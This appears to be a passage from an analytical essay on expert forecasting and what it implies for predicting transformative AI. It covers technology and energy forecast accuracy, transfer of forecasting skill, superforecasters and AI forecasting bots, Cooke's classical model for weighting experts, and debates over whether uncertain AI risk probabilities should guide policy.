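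The reviews agree that forecasts about information technology are unusually accurate. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's predictions about computers and communications came true, far more than in any other field. In Kott and Perconti's sample, forecasts about sensing, communication and command scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, though they could not explain why. Albright's explanation is that computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more powerful by 1967, so forecasters had a reliable trend to extend.

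### Are top experts too optimistic?

Tichy (2004), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, asked whether studies of the future should rely on top specialists or on a broader group. He used two large Delphi studies of technology, one in Germany in 1993 and one in Austria in 1998, in which participants rated their own expertise. Tichy concluded that self-rating is an acceptable way to select experts, but that those who rate themselves highest tend to be too optimistic. They are personally involved in the technology and underestimate how hard it is to turn an idea into a product and get people to use it.

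Tichy's evidence shows that top experts and other participants differed in how hopeful they were, but not which group was more accurate, because many of the long-range answers could not be checked only a few years later. Reviewers of a Delphi study at least don't have to guess what each forecaster meant, since the organisers write the statements and everyone judges the same ones.

Some outcomes are known for the wind survey, and the more optimistic leading experts were more accurate. Tichy's explanation may still be right about many technologies, since Hinton made much the same mistake about radiologists. Whether optimists were more accurate about renewable energy as a whole depends on which optimists we choose. The American government's energy forecasters repeatedly underestimated wind and solar power, but the most enthusiastic supporters of earlier decades expected the world to switch to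 renewables much faster than it did, according to ASME's *Missing the Mark on Renewables*.

### How far this applies to AI

Specialists expected too little of solar power, wind and batteries in the 2010s and too much of nuclear power, so experts are not too optimistic as a general rule. Readers therefore can't correct a machine-learning researcher's date for AGI by assuming that experts always err in one direction and adding or subtracting ten years.

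The type of technology may help predict the direction of the error. Solar panels and batteries are small, standard products that factories make by the million, while a nuclear power station is a huge project that engineers adapt to each site. Gambhir and colleagues cite several studies in which small or standardised technologies became cheaper faster. AI has features of both. Developers can copy a trained model almost for free, but they need data centres and power stations, which take years to build. Forecasters could easily underestimate what the models will do and overestimate how quickly companies can build the infrastructure to run them.

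Studies of expert forecasts find overconfidence more consistently than optimism or pessimism. Experts' ranges for the cost of energy technologies missed the true cost too often, and the cost of wind fell below most experts' very low estimates. A sensible reader would widen an AI expert's range in both directions, although the energy studies can't show by how much.

Forecasts about computers have been more accurate than forecasts about other technologies. This is encouraging for forecasts of the price of computing power, but less so for forecasts of transformative AI, which also depends on many other things.

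Energy forecasters also had advantages that AI forecasters lack. Wind and solar engineering were established disciplines with decades of cost data in consistent units, and the kilowatt-hour had an agreed definition. Forecasts based on Wright's law require this kind of record. The law might be used to forecast the price of running a model of a given ability, but no equivalent data series measures how close AI is to transforming society. Most of the energy results also cover ten years or less, and Fye and colleagues found that forecast accuracy drops sharply beyond that.

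Offshore wind in 2015 is probably the closest parallel to advanced AI, because it had little useful cost history, and the trend in that history was in the wrong direction. Expert judgement was more accurate than extrapolating the trend, which is a reason to consult experts when a technology is about to change course. But the experts still badly misjudged how fast costs would change.

It may also help to ask experts about things they can see. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024 for technologies too new to have a cost history. Experts rate how complex each component is and how much it has to be customised, and researchers then look up how fast the costs of similar components fell. When Sievert and colleagues tested the method on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the forecast ranges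 overlapped with the true costs by 83–100%. A similar method might work for AI adoption. Managers could rate how much a firm would have to reorganise to use an AI system, and economists could compare the answers with how fast earlier business technologies spread.

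## Whether forecasting skill carries over between subjects

Anyone who chooses forecasters of transformative AI by their records has to assume that skill at one kind of question carries over to another. Psychologists call this transfer. Forecasters rely on it when:

- a specialist predicts something outside their own subject, such as an economist predicting what AI will be able to do
- a skilled generalist, such as a superforecaster, takes up a subject they have never studied
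- someone with a good record over months makes forecasts for decades ahead

A superforecaster who estimates when AGI will arrive has to learn a new subject and forecast much further ahead than usual, and could succeed at one but fail at the other.

### Tetlock's study of political experts

The best-known evidence about specialists comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about twenty years, 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism made more than 82,000 predictions, some in their own fields and some outside them, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. Other accounts give about 28,000 forecasts, probably because they count each question once. A typical question asked for the probabilities of three outcomes, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying about the same.

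Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, recall that specialists struggled to beat either experts from other fields or a simple rule based on past frequencies when forecasting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Most of the questions concerned the next one, three or five years.

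If a specialist on Russia forecasts Nigerian politics nearly as well as the Nigeria specialists do, forecasting skill may carry over well between countries. But the result would be the same if the Nigeria specialists' extra knowledge didn't help on these questions. Their trouble with the simple rule suggests that this is at least part of the explanation. The outsiders were also well-educated people who followed world affairs, and Russian politics is much closer to Nigerian politics than to machine learning.

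How the experts thought mattered more to their accuracy than what they specialised in. Tetlock divided them into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who look for whatever approach suits the problem. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) gives the example of a hedgehog economist who predicts that every government intervention will fail. According to a summary by CXO Advisory, foxes were more accurate than hedgehogs in short-term and longer-term forecasts, both inside and outside their own fields. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term forecasts in their own fields, perhaps because people who know more can find more reasons to believe their big idea. Even the best foxes were much less accurate than formal statistical models.

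### The dart-throwing chimp

Tetlock and colleagues write that the study did not show that experts in general predict no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts, although people often summarise the book that way. They add that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, for example, describes many experts as having difficulty beating a random guess. Tetlock did use the chimp as a baseline for pure chance, and told Knowledge at Wharton that some people can't beat it. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, concludes more carefully that experts are bad at forecasting, other people are worse, and simple algorithms are better than either.

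Forecasters can also know a good deal and still score worse than chance if they are too confident. Suppose that a question has three possible outcomes and the chimp gives each a probability of one third. Adding up the squared errors for the three outcomes gives the chimp a Brier score of 0.67 every time. An expert who gives 90% to one outcome and 5% to each of the others scores 0.015 when right and 1.715 when wrong. If the expert is right 60% of the time, the average score is

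0.6 × 0.015 + 0.4 × 1.715 = 0.70

The expert picks the right outcome nearly twice as often as the chimp but gets a slightly worse score. If the expert had the same knowledge but gave honest probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, the expert would score 0.56 and easily beat the chimp.

### Superforecasters

In 2011 IARPA, the American intelligence research agency, launched a public forecasting tournament. *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff* describes how five university-based teams answered hundreds of questions over four years, such as whether North Korea would launch a multi-stage missile before 10 May 2014. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped lead, won the first two rounds. *Compromising improves forecasting* attributes the win partly to training and to tracking each forecaster's skill. The project called its most accurate forecasters superforecasters.

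Nobody could have specialized in every country and subject the tournament covered. People who did well across so many questions must therefore have had some skill that carried over, at least between short-run questions about world affairs.

It is harder to establish whether superforecasters beat specialists on the specialists' own subjects than whether they beat the public or simple models. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, Technicalities, Yagudin and Arb (2022) think the evidence that some teams of forecasters do better than large crowds and simple statistical rules is sound, but that most of the interest in superforecasters comes from reports that they beat experts.

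The most famous version of that claim is that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could see classified information. The figure became public through a leak to the newspaper columnist David Ignatius, and much of the data is still classified. The analysts chose which questions to answer, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have forecast the price of the rouble. Outsiders don't know how often the superforecasters were competing with analysts who were forecasting on their own subjects. The analysts also traded in a prediction market, while the Good Judgment Project combined its members' probabilities with a formula. A good formula can beat a small market even when the forecasters are equally skilled.

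There is better evidence that generalists can match specialists. In the Forecasting Research Institute's XPT, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts on short-run questions in the experts' own fields, although the superforecasters did worse on AI. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* notes that a group of practised forecasters on Metaculus, most of them not specialists, seems to have beaten disease-modelling experts on several questions.

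### Studies outside geopolitics

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) tested whether social scientists can predict changes in society. Teams of researchers forecast up to twelve monthly measures of American life during the first year of the pandemic, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. In the first of two tournaments, 86 teams competed against 802 members of the public, and everyone saw the same three years of past data.

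Overall, the scientists were no more accurate than the public, though they did better on four of the twelve measures. They beat all three simple comparison methods (the historical average, a random walk and a straight-line trend) on only one measure. In the second tournament, six months later, 120 teams beat all three on five measures.

Grossmann and colleagues found that teams were slightly more accurate if a member had published research on the measure they were forecasting, or had taken part in a forecasting tournament before. Each of these explained only about 1% of the variation in accuracy, and the result for tournament experience was barely significant. Confidence was unrelated to accuracy. Scientists who relied on theory or intuition alone did no better than the public, while those who used past data did better. Forecasters can use past data in almost any subject.

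The social scientists' knowledge may also have failed to carry over to forecasting. They mostly study individuals and small groups, often in laboratories, and many never learn to build predictive models. A researcher can know why some people are prejudiced without being able to predict how the national average level of prejudice will change next month.

Specialists did better at predicting experiments. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academics and non-experts to forecast how 15 ways of paying or encouraging people would affect how hard they worked on a task. The academics' average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of individual forecasts. As a group, the academics were more accurate than the non-experts, though no better at ranking the 15 methods. But a forecaster's citations, academic rank, field and experience in similar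 settings were unrelated to accuracy. Effort and ability shown during the exercise predicted accuracy better, so a short test would have been a better way to choose forecasters from among the academics than reading their CVs.

In a tournament based at the University of Waterloo in Canada, specialists, superforecasters and members of the public answered the same questions from 2022 to 2024. Forecasting Human Welfare's *Domain and Indicator Selection* lists the four measures: carbon dioxide emissions, infant mortality, poverty in the United States, and armed conflicts in which no government takes part. *Does participation in forecasting tournaments PROMOTE intellectual humility?* (Lau, 2022) describes what seems to be the same project, with 24 superforecasters and 19 specialists. A comparison of groups this small can detect only large differences in accuracy.

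*Predicting progress*, which appears to report the tournament's results, covers 520 people. Intellectual humility, or recognizing the limits of one's own knowledge, consistently predicted accuracy, while intelligence and political ideology did little to predict it. Humble forecasters updated their predictions more often and gave better-calibrated ranges. The more accurate forecasters wrote about past frequencies and uncertainty, while the less accurate ones tended to be pessimistic about everything. Like Tetlock's work on foxes, these findings suggest that some good habits help in several subjects, but they don't show that such habits can make up for knowing little about the subject.

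### Outsiders who solve problems

Outsiders sometimes do better than specialists at solving technical problems. *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2010) examines 166 scientific problems that companies had opened to outside solvers, with more than 12,000 scientists taking part. The further a scientist's field was from the problem's, the more likely they were to submit a winning solution.

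This is weak evidence that outsiders can forecast, because a company can test each solution and needs only one that works. Suppose that 1,000 outsiders each have a 0.5% chance of solving a problem. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.995^1000 = 99.3%

If 1,000 people each gave a date for AGI, one of the dates might be exactly right, but nobody could tell which until AGI arrived. A policymaker therefore has to rely on the average or on a few chosen people, and 995 bad answers out of 1,000 do much more harm to an average than to a search for one good solution. Outsiders may still help a forecasting team if they suggest possibilities that the specialists can check.

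### AI systems as general forecasters

AI forecasting bots are a useful test of whether one forecaster can do well in many subjects. Most are general-purpose language models connected to news-search software. In spring 2026, 173 bots entered a Metaculus contest with 297 scored questions, including how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would begin the process of going public.

Forecasters can only be ranked against one another, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, because even a perfect record means little if the questions were easy. Metaculus (2026) therefore compares a team of the best bots with a team of professional forecasters on the same questions. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals led by about 20 points per question. On yes-or-no questions, the score is

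100 × ln(professionals' probability ÷ bots' probability)

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. A 20-point lead means that the professionals typically gave the true outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did (e^0.2 = 1.22).

A year later, that lead had almost disappeared. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by only 0.26 points, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). AI systems also improved in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. A bot run by Metaculus came 33rd in spring 2026, ahead of nearly all of the 1,130 human entrants. In September, AI systems took the top two places, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

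The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI has probably caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, but these results are harder to interpret. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the current price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 forecasters scored worse than they would have by copying that price, and that none clearly beat it. The superforecasters' median and the best AI system both came close. The tie on these questions may therefore show mainly that both stayed near the price.

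The contests are still good evidence that one set of methods works across many short-run subjects. Of the people who built winning bots for Metaculus in autumn 2025, 86% combined several forecasts for each question. Those who carefully calculated past frequencies tended to score higher. But these systems also draw on subject knowledge, since language models are trained on text about nearly every field. They depend heavily on current information too. In one test that Metaculus cites, a system's Brier score became 3.6 times worse when it could not search.

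The contest questions resolve within months, so none of this shows that AI can forecast decades ahead. Asking a model in 2026 to forecast the period from 2000 to 2020 would not test this, because the model has read about what happened. Telling it to ignore what it knows doesn't work well. In another test, models that pretended not to know the outcomes had Brier scores that differed by 52% from those of models that didn't know them.

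### From months to decades

There is very little direct evidence on forecasts of ten years or more. Older forecasts are often hard to score, and Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives several examples. One from 1980 predicted a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000, which was only about 3% too high. But it gave no probability or range, so it can't show whether the forecaster was well calibrated.

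The most relevant study began as a small addition to Tetlock's original project. In 1988 and 1997 he asked how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. In 1988, 13 people answered, including 4 specialists in nuclear weapons. In 1997, 34 people answered, including 11 nuclear specialists and 9 specialists in border disputes. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

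The nuclear specialists did well. The table gives some of the average 25-year forecasts from Tetlock and colleagues' follow-up article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024):

| Country | Specialists | Others | Declared itself a nuclear power in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
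| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
| Japan | 5% | 10% | No |

If one country that became a nuclear power and one that did not are picked at random, the specialists' 25-year forecasts gave the first a higher probability 97% of the time, and the other forecasters' did so 89% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time. Specialists had no advantage in forecasts about borders, where both groups became much less accurate over longer periods.

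The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that the difference arises because specialists have an advantage when events have regular causes that outsiders don't already know. A country needs certain technology and motives to build a bomb, and a specialist can check for both. But borders change for many local reasons, and few people can know the politics of Sudan, Ukraine and Ethiopia equally well.

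The specialists' success depends on very few events. If we treat each group's average as a single forecast, about three-quarters of the specialists' advantage in squared error over 25 years comes from India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues admit that the questions were fairly easy, that the measures of expertise were crude, and that forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. Forecasters answered in steps of 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero.

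The study gives some evidence that short-run accuracy carries over to longer periods in the same subject. The nuclear specialists were ahead at five years and further ahead at 25. But these results overlap, because the same event could count at more than one period. Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests, for instance, counted as a success for the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts made in 1997. The people who kept their accuracy best were also specialists, so the result doesn't show that a generalist with a good record on next year's questions can forecast accurately 25 years ahead.

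Long-range forecasting also takes a skill that contests about the next few months hardly test, which is working out how risk builds up. If an event has the same chance *f* of happening in each of *T* periods, and the periods are independent, its chance of happening at least once is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

If an event has a 20% chance of happening in each five-year period, it has a 36% chance of happening within ten years and a 67% chance within 25. Most forecasters who gave a chance of 10% or more for the first five years raised it too little for the longer periods. The nuclear specialists' forecasts came closest to this calculation, although it would be wrong if the risk changed over time.

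A single event can also reverse a good record on rare disasters. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 25 years at 11%, while the others put it at 18%. The specialists scored better because it did not happen. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. For the next hundred years the two groups gave almost the same chance, 40% and 42%, so even a reliable record would not have helped anyone choose between them.

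In the XPT, short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to people's estimates of catastrophe by 2100. Results from longer-range forecasts will take a long time to arrive. Forecasting Human Welfare has collected forecasts for twenty years ahead, and Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data* has forecasts of 30 measures of progress over the next century. The last of Tetlock's questions, on nuclear war, will resolve in 2097.

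## How to weigh and act on judgements with no long-range record

Policymakers can't wait until 2097 to learn whose forecasts to trust. If they ask several experts about transformative AI, they must decide how to combine the answers and how much to rely on the result when none of the experts has a long-range record.

### Equal weight for people or for fields

The simplest rule gives each person the same weight. Another gives each field the same weight and divides it among the field's members. The two rules can produce quite different forecasts, as this invented panel shows:

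| Field | People | Each person's chance of transformative AI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | 6 | 50% |
| Economics | 3 | 20% |
| History of technology | 1 | 10% |

If each person gets equal weight, the combined forecast is 0.6 × 50 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 37%. If each field gets equal weight, it is (50 + 20 + 10) ÷ 3, or about 27%.

Which rule is better depends on how often people in the same field make the same mistakes. If *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two of them, then *n* people are worth

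*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. If *r* is 0, the six AI researchers count as six and each person should have equal weight. If *r* is 1, they count as one, and each field should have equal weight. If *r* is 0.5, the AI researchers are worth 1.7 people and the economists 1.5, which gives a combined forecast of 30%. This assumes that everyone is equally accurate and that errors in different fields are unrelated. Nobody can measure *r* for transformative AI, because there are no outcomes yet.

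When fields are weighted equally, the forecast also depends on how the organisers define them. If they count three of the AI researchers as roboticists and treat robotics as a separate field, the forecast rises from 27% to 32.5%. Equal weighting by field also gives the only historian a third of the weight. If the historian's estimate rose from 10% to 40%, the combined forecast would rise by ten points, rather than the three it would rise if each person had equal weight. LEAP gives each of its four communities a quarter of the weight, but each has dozens of people, so no one person has so much influence on the forecast.

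### Weight by reputation

Organisers could instead give more weight to the people their colleagues rate most highly. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested whether such people are more accurate. At six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, 123 specialists in subjects such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity rated themselves and one another from 0 to 10. They then answered five to ten factual questions about their subject, discussed them and answered again.

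The participants largely agreed about who the best experts were. Correlations between people's self-ratings and their peers' ratings of them ranged from 0.68 to 0.94, even though some groups had mostly just met. But peer ratings did not correlate statistically significantly with accuracy in any workshop.

The workshops had at most 25 participants each, so Burgman and colleagues could have missed a modest relationship between how highly people were rated and how accurate they were. After the discussions, the correlations averaged about 0.2 in favour of highly rated people, which would explain only about 4% of the variation in accuracy. Discussion helped more, since it made the average participant more accurate in every workshop.

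Later studies had similar results. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* examined 76 people's answers to questions about managing natural resources. Their titles, ages and employers made no clear difference to accuracy, although those who had published at least one paper or report were somewhat better calibrated. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* asked people to predict whether repeating a study would reproduce its findings. Education, publications and experience had no detectable relationship with accuracy, but scores on a numeracy test had a moderate one.

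### Cooke's classical model

Weighting people by tested accuracy requires questions with answers that can be checked. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for this, called the classical model, which researchers have used to study nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and food poisoning. Experts answer the questions of interest along with seed questions, often about ten, from their own field. They don't know the answers to the seed questions, but the analysts do or soon will.

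For each quantity, an expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth will fall in these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time in the long run. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, measures the departure from these shares with

2*N* × Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ* ÷ *pᵢ*)

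where *N* is the number of seed questions, *sᵢ* is the share of true answers that fell in interval *i*, and *pᵢ* is the share that should have fallen there.

Suppose that half of the true answers to ten seed questions fall outside an expert's 5–95% range:

| Where the truth fell | Expected share | True answers | Observed share | *N* × *s* × ln(*s* ÷ *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.05 | 2 | 0.2 | 2.77 |
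| Between 5% and 50% | 0.45 | 3 | 0.3 | −1.22 |
| Between 50% and 95% | 0.45 | 2 | 0.2 | −1.62 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.05 | 3 | 0.3 | 5.38 |

The last column adds up to 5.31, and doubling that gives 10.6. If the expert is well calibrated and the questions are independent, this statistic roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would get a value at least this large, here 0.014. The approximation is rough with only ten questions.

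If all five misses had been above the range, the score would be 0.0006, because the expert would be biased as well as overconfident. An expert with one miss, and the other nine answers split five and four around the median, would score 0.68.

Experts could avoid misses by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke also uses an information score, which rewards narrow ones. It compares the expert's distribution with a background distribution, usually one that treats every value in a wide range as equally likely. If *rᵢ* is the share of that wide range in interval *i*, the score for one question is

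Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ* ÷ *rᵢ*)

Suppose the wide range runs from 0 to 100. An expert whose quantiles are 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23, and one whose quantiles are 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. The score doesn't depend on the true value, so an expert can score high just by being overconfident.

Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their average information score. If the expert with wide ranges missed once and the one with narrow ranges missed half the time, their products would be 0.68 × 0.23 = 0.16 and 0.014 × 1.15 = 0.016, so the first expert would have about ten times the weight. Analysts also drop experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off, which they choose to make the combined forecast do as well as possible on the seed questions.

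The analysts then use these weights to average the experts' whole distributions. Averaging the quantiles is easier but can produce absurd results. If one expert is 90% sure that a number lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging their quantiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider unlikely. Averaging the distributions keeps both original ranges as possibilities.

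### Does it beat equal weights?

Weights based on the seed questions will look good on those same questions, so a fairer test calculates the weights from some of the questions and checks the combined forecast on the rest. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this for 33 studies, using about 80% of the questions to set the weights. Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights on the product of calibration and information in 26 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the comparison to 49 studies, and Cooke's weights did better in 42.

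Cooke's weights did better because they gave narrower ranges. On the questions held back for testing, the average calibration score was 0.43 with Cooke's weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5, so the loss of calibration is small. But someone worried about overconfident AI forecasts might prefer the wider ranges that equal weights produce.

Cooke took part in both of these tests of his own method, and some other researchers found less benefit. Robert Clemen found that Cooke's weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. According to Colson and Cooke, *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (Lin and Cheng, 2009) found no significant difference between the two methods across 40 studies, although Lin and Cheng's earlier analysis of 28 had favoured Cooke's weights.

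These researchers removed one seed question at a time and predicted its answer from the others, a method Colson and Cooke consider biased against performance weights. In their example, two experts put the chance that a coin lands heads at 80% and 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both experts get the same weight and the combined forecast is 50%. But if an analyst removes one of the tails, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the forecast probability of the missing tail falls to 32%. Removing a head causes the same problem in reverse. The objection is sound, but the disputed tests still leave the size of the benefit from performance weights uncertain.

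Differences in accuracy between experts seem to be real. About three-quarters of the 530 experts in the 49 studies had calibration scores below 0.05. For each study, Cooke and colleagues also randomly shuffled the answers to each question among the panel's members 1,000 times. If the differences were just luck, the real panel's average calibration score should be higher than 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three studies, but it was higher in 20.

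People who want only a single best estimate can still benefit from asking experts for ranges. When Cooke and colleagues averaged the experts' medians, the typical error was 1.46 times as large as when they averaged the full distributions with equal weights and took the median of the result, and 1.65 times as large as when they used performance weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the full distributions, and performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%.

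### Seed questions for transformative AI

For a panel on transformative AI, the seed questions could cover different parts of the subject:

| Field | Possible seed question | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | How long a software task will AI be able to complete next year? | Which abilities would transform the economy |
| Energy and hardware | How much electricity will new data centres use next year? | How much computing power advanced AI needs |
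| Business adoption | What share of firms will use AI to make their products next year? | Whether firms will reorganise around AI |
| Growth economics | How fast will productivity grow in the industries that use AI most? | The effects of AI that can do nearly all work |

These seed questions all have answers within a year or two and come from the experts' own fields. But Cooke's method assumes that experts who are well calibrated on the seed questions will be well calibrated on the question of interest. That is reasonable when both concern the same volcano. It is harder to justify for transformative AI, where the question of interest is on a different subject and looks much further ahead.

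An accurate forecast about AI can also have little to do with AI's economic effects. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extended a trend in the ratings of chess programs and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues cite this in *Forecasting AI Progress* as a rare success. The prediction would have been an excellent answer to a seed question, but chess programs did not transform the economy.

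Many AI seed questions also depend on the same few developments. Suppose one unexpected advance in language models caused most of the five misses in the worked example, so the ten questions provided only as much evidence as three independent ones. Cooke's method already uses a smaller *N* to make scores comparable when experts answer different numbers of questions. Setting *N* to 3 in the same way would raise the calibration score from 0.014 to 0.36. The expert would no longer look especially overconfident, and the test would barely separate good forecasters from bad ones.

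Weighting forecasters by their accuracy may also make little difference to the final forecast. It changes the average only if accurate forecasters give different answers from inaccurate ones, and in the XPT, short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to estimates of catastrophe by 2100.

Sarma and colleagues propose frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. They consider it an open problem to turn such records into weights for longer forecasts, and see no empirical basis yet for weighing subject knowledge against forecasting skill. Until there is one, giving each field equal weight is easier to defend than assigning precise weights based on performance. A panel could still use seed questions to find members whose ranges are far too narrow.

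### Giving each field its own part of the question

Instead of asking everyone for a date, organisers could give each field only the part it knows. For transformative AI by 2050, the calculation might be

P(capability) × P(adoption | capability) × P(large effects | capability and adoption)

where the line means "given". AI researchers would estimate the first probability, people who study business the second, and growth economists the third. If they answered 60%, 50% and 50%, the result would be 15%. Nobody would have to trespass on another field, and readers could see which part was responsible for a low or high answer.

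Small errors can build up, though. If each of the three answers is ten percentage points too low, the correct result is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 25%. Errors partly cancel if they are independent, but not if they are all in the same direction. Adding more steps also lowers the result. Ten steps that are each 90% likely give only 35%. Organisers who divide the question very finely may therefore get a low forecast without learning anything new about AI.

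Dependence between the steps is a more serious problem. Suppose there is an even chance that the world turns out to be favourable to AI, with cheap computing and relaxed regulation, or unfavourable. Each of the three steps is 90% likely to succeed in the favourable world and 20% likely in the other. A specialist who considers one step alone will correctly put it at 55%, and multiplying the three answers gives

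0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55 = 17%

But the true chance that all three steps succeed is

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 37%

The specialists go wrong by ignoring the word "given". If AI has become capable enough, the world is probably the favourable one, so the chance of adoption is 77% rather than 55%. If firms have adopted it too, the chance of large effects is 87%. Multiplying 55%, 77% and 87% gives the right answer. But to reach these figures, the specialist on adoption has to understand what success in AI research implies about the rest of the world, and dividing the question was supposed to make that unnecessary.

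Dependence can also make the simple product too high. For example, very capable AI might frighten governments into restricting it, which would make adoption less likely. Sarma and colleagues report that researchers disagree about how closely capability and adoption are linked. Some expect highly capable systems to solve the problems that slow their own adoption, while others think that liability, regulation and reorganisation will cause delays however good the systems are.

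A single chain of steps can also leave out other routes to the same result. AI might transform society by speeding up scientific research, even if few ordinary firms use it. Dividing the question into steps is therefore most useful for finding out where people disagree. If the organisers also want an overall probability, the specialists should see one another's answers and reasons before giving their own conditional probabilities.

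### Karnofsky's case for not waiting

None of these methods gives a forecast that every expert has reason to accept, so many people would prefer to wait before acting. In 2021 Karnofsky imagined a sceptic who wants to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised one another's work and agree as closely as climate scientists do. He gave three reasons for acting sooner.

The first is that there may not be time. Karnofsky compared the arrival of transformative AI to a slower, higher-stakes version of the COVID-19 pandemic, in which each extra year of preparation is valuable. He also imagined that greenhouse gas emissions had begun to rise only recently and that climate science did not exist, and argued that it would be a bad idea to spend decades building the field before trying to cut emissions.

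This argument shows that waiting can do harm, but acting early can too. Sarma and colleagues point out that money spent on speculative dangers isn't available for present ones, and that badly designed rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions people never attempted.

Karnofsky's second reason is that taking the idea seriously may be the best way to find out what is wrong with it. When he and his colleagues first presented their arguments to AI researchers and economists, the arguments were too vague to refute. They wrote Open Philanthropy's reports partly to give critics something definite to attack. Karnofsky became more convinced in the process, but accepted that the best critics might still think the subject too silly to discuss. He argued that these critics would have more reason to respond if more people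 believed the idea.

Later events partly support him, because many of the economists and forecasters who now work on the subject disagree with his conclusions. But his argument is a better reason to publish and debate a claim than to base expensive policies on it. Publicity can also attract people who already agree.

The third reason is that someone who ignores every idea without expert consensus can never be among the first to act on an important one. GiveWell looks for charities with very strong evidence, but Karnofsky thinks that applying its standards everywhere would rule out some of the best opportunities to do good. He would likewise accept some risk of fooling himself for the chance to act early on an important idea.

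An obvious objection is that most alarming ideas outside the mainstream are false, so a rule that lets in the true ones will also let in many false ones. Karnofsky partly meets this objection by asking people to look hard for flaws first. But laypeople who need experts because they can't judge the technical arguments may miss the flaws for the same reason.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

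The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the opposing case in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They considered three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of similar cases, but there are no past cases of AI causing human extinction. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact partly from physical theory, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The third way is personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates made this way are too close to guesses for governments to rely on.

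They also argue that a good forecasting record doesn't solve the problem, because it is weak evidence of skill at forecasting very unlikely events. A simple calculation supports them. If 100 unrelated events each have a 1% chance of happening, there is a 37% chance that none will. If none does, a forecaster who gave each a 0.1% chance would look excellent despite being wrong by a factor of ten.

They also argue, on grounds of legitimacy, that governments need to justify restrictions to people who reasonably disagree, and that a number others have no good reason to accept is a poor justification.

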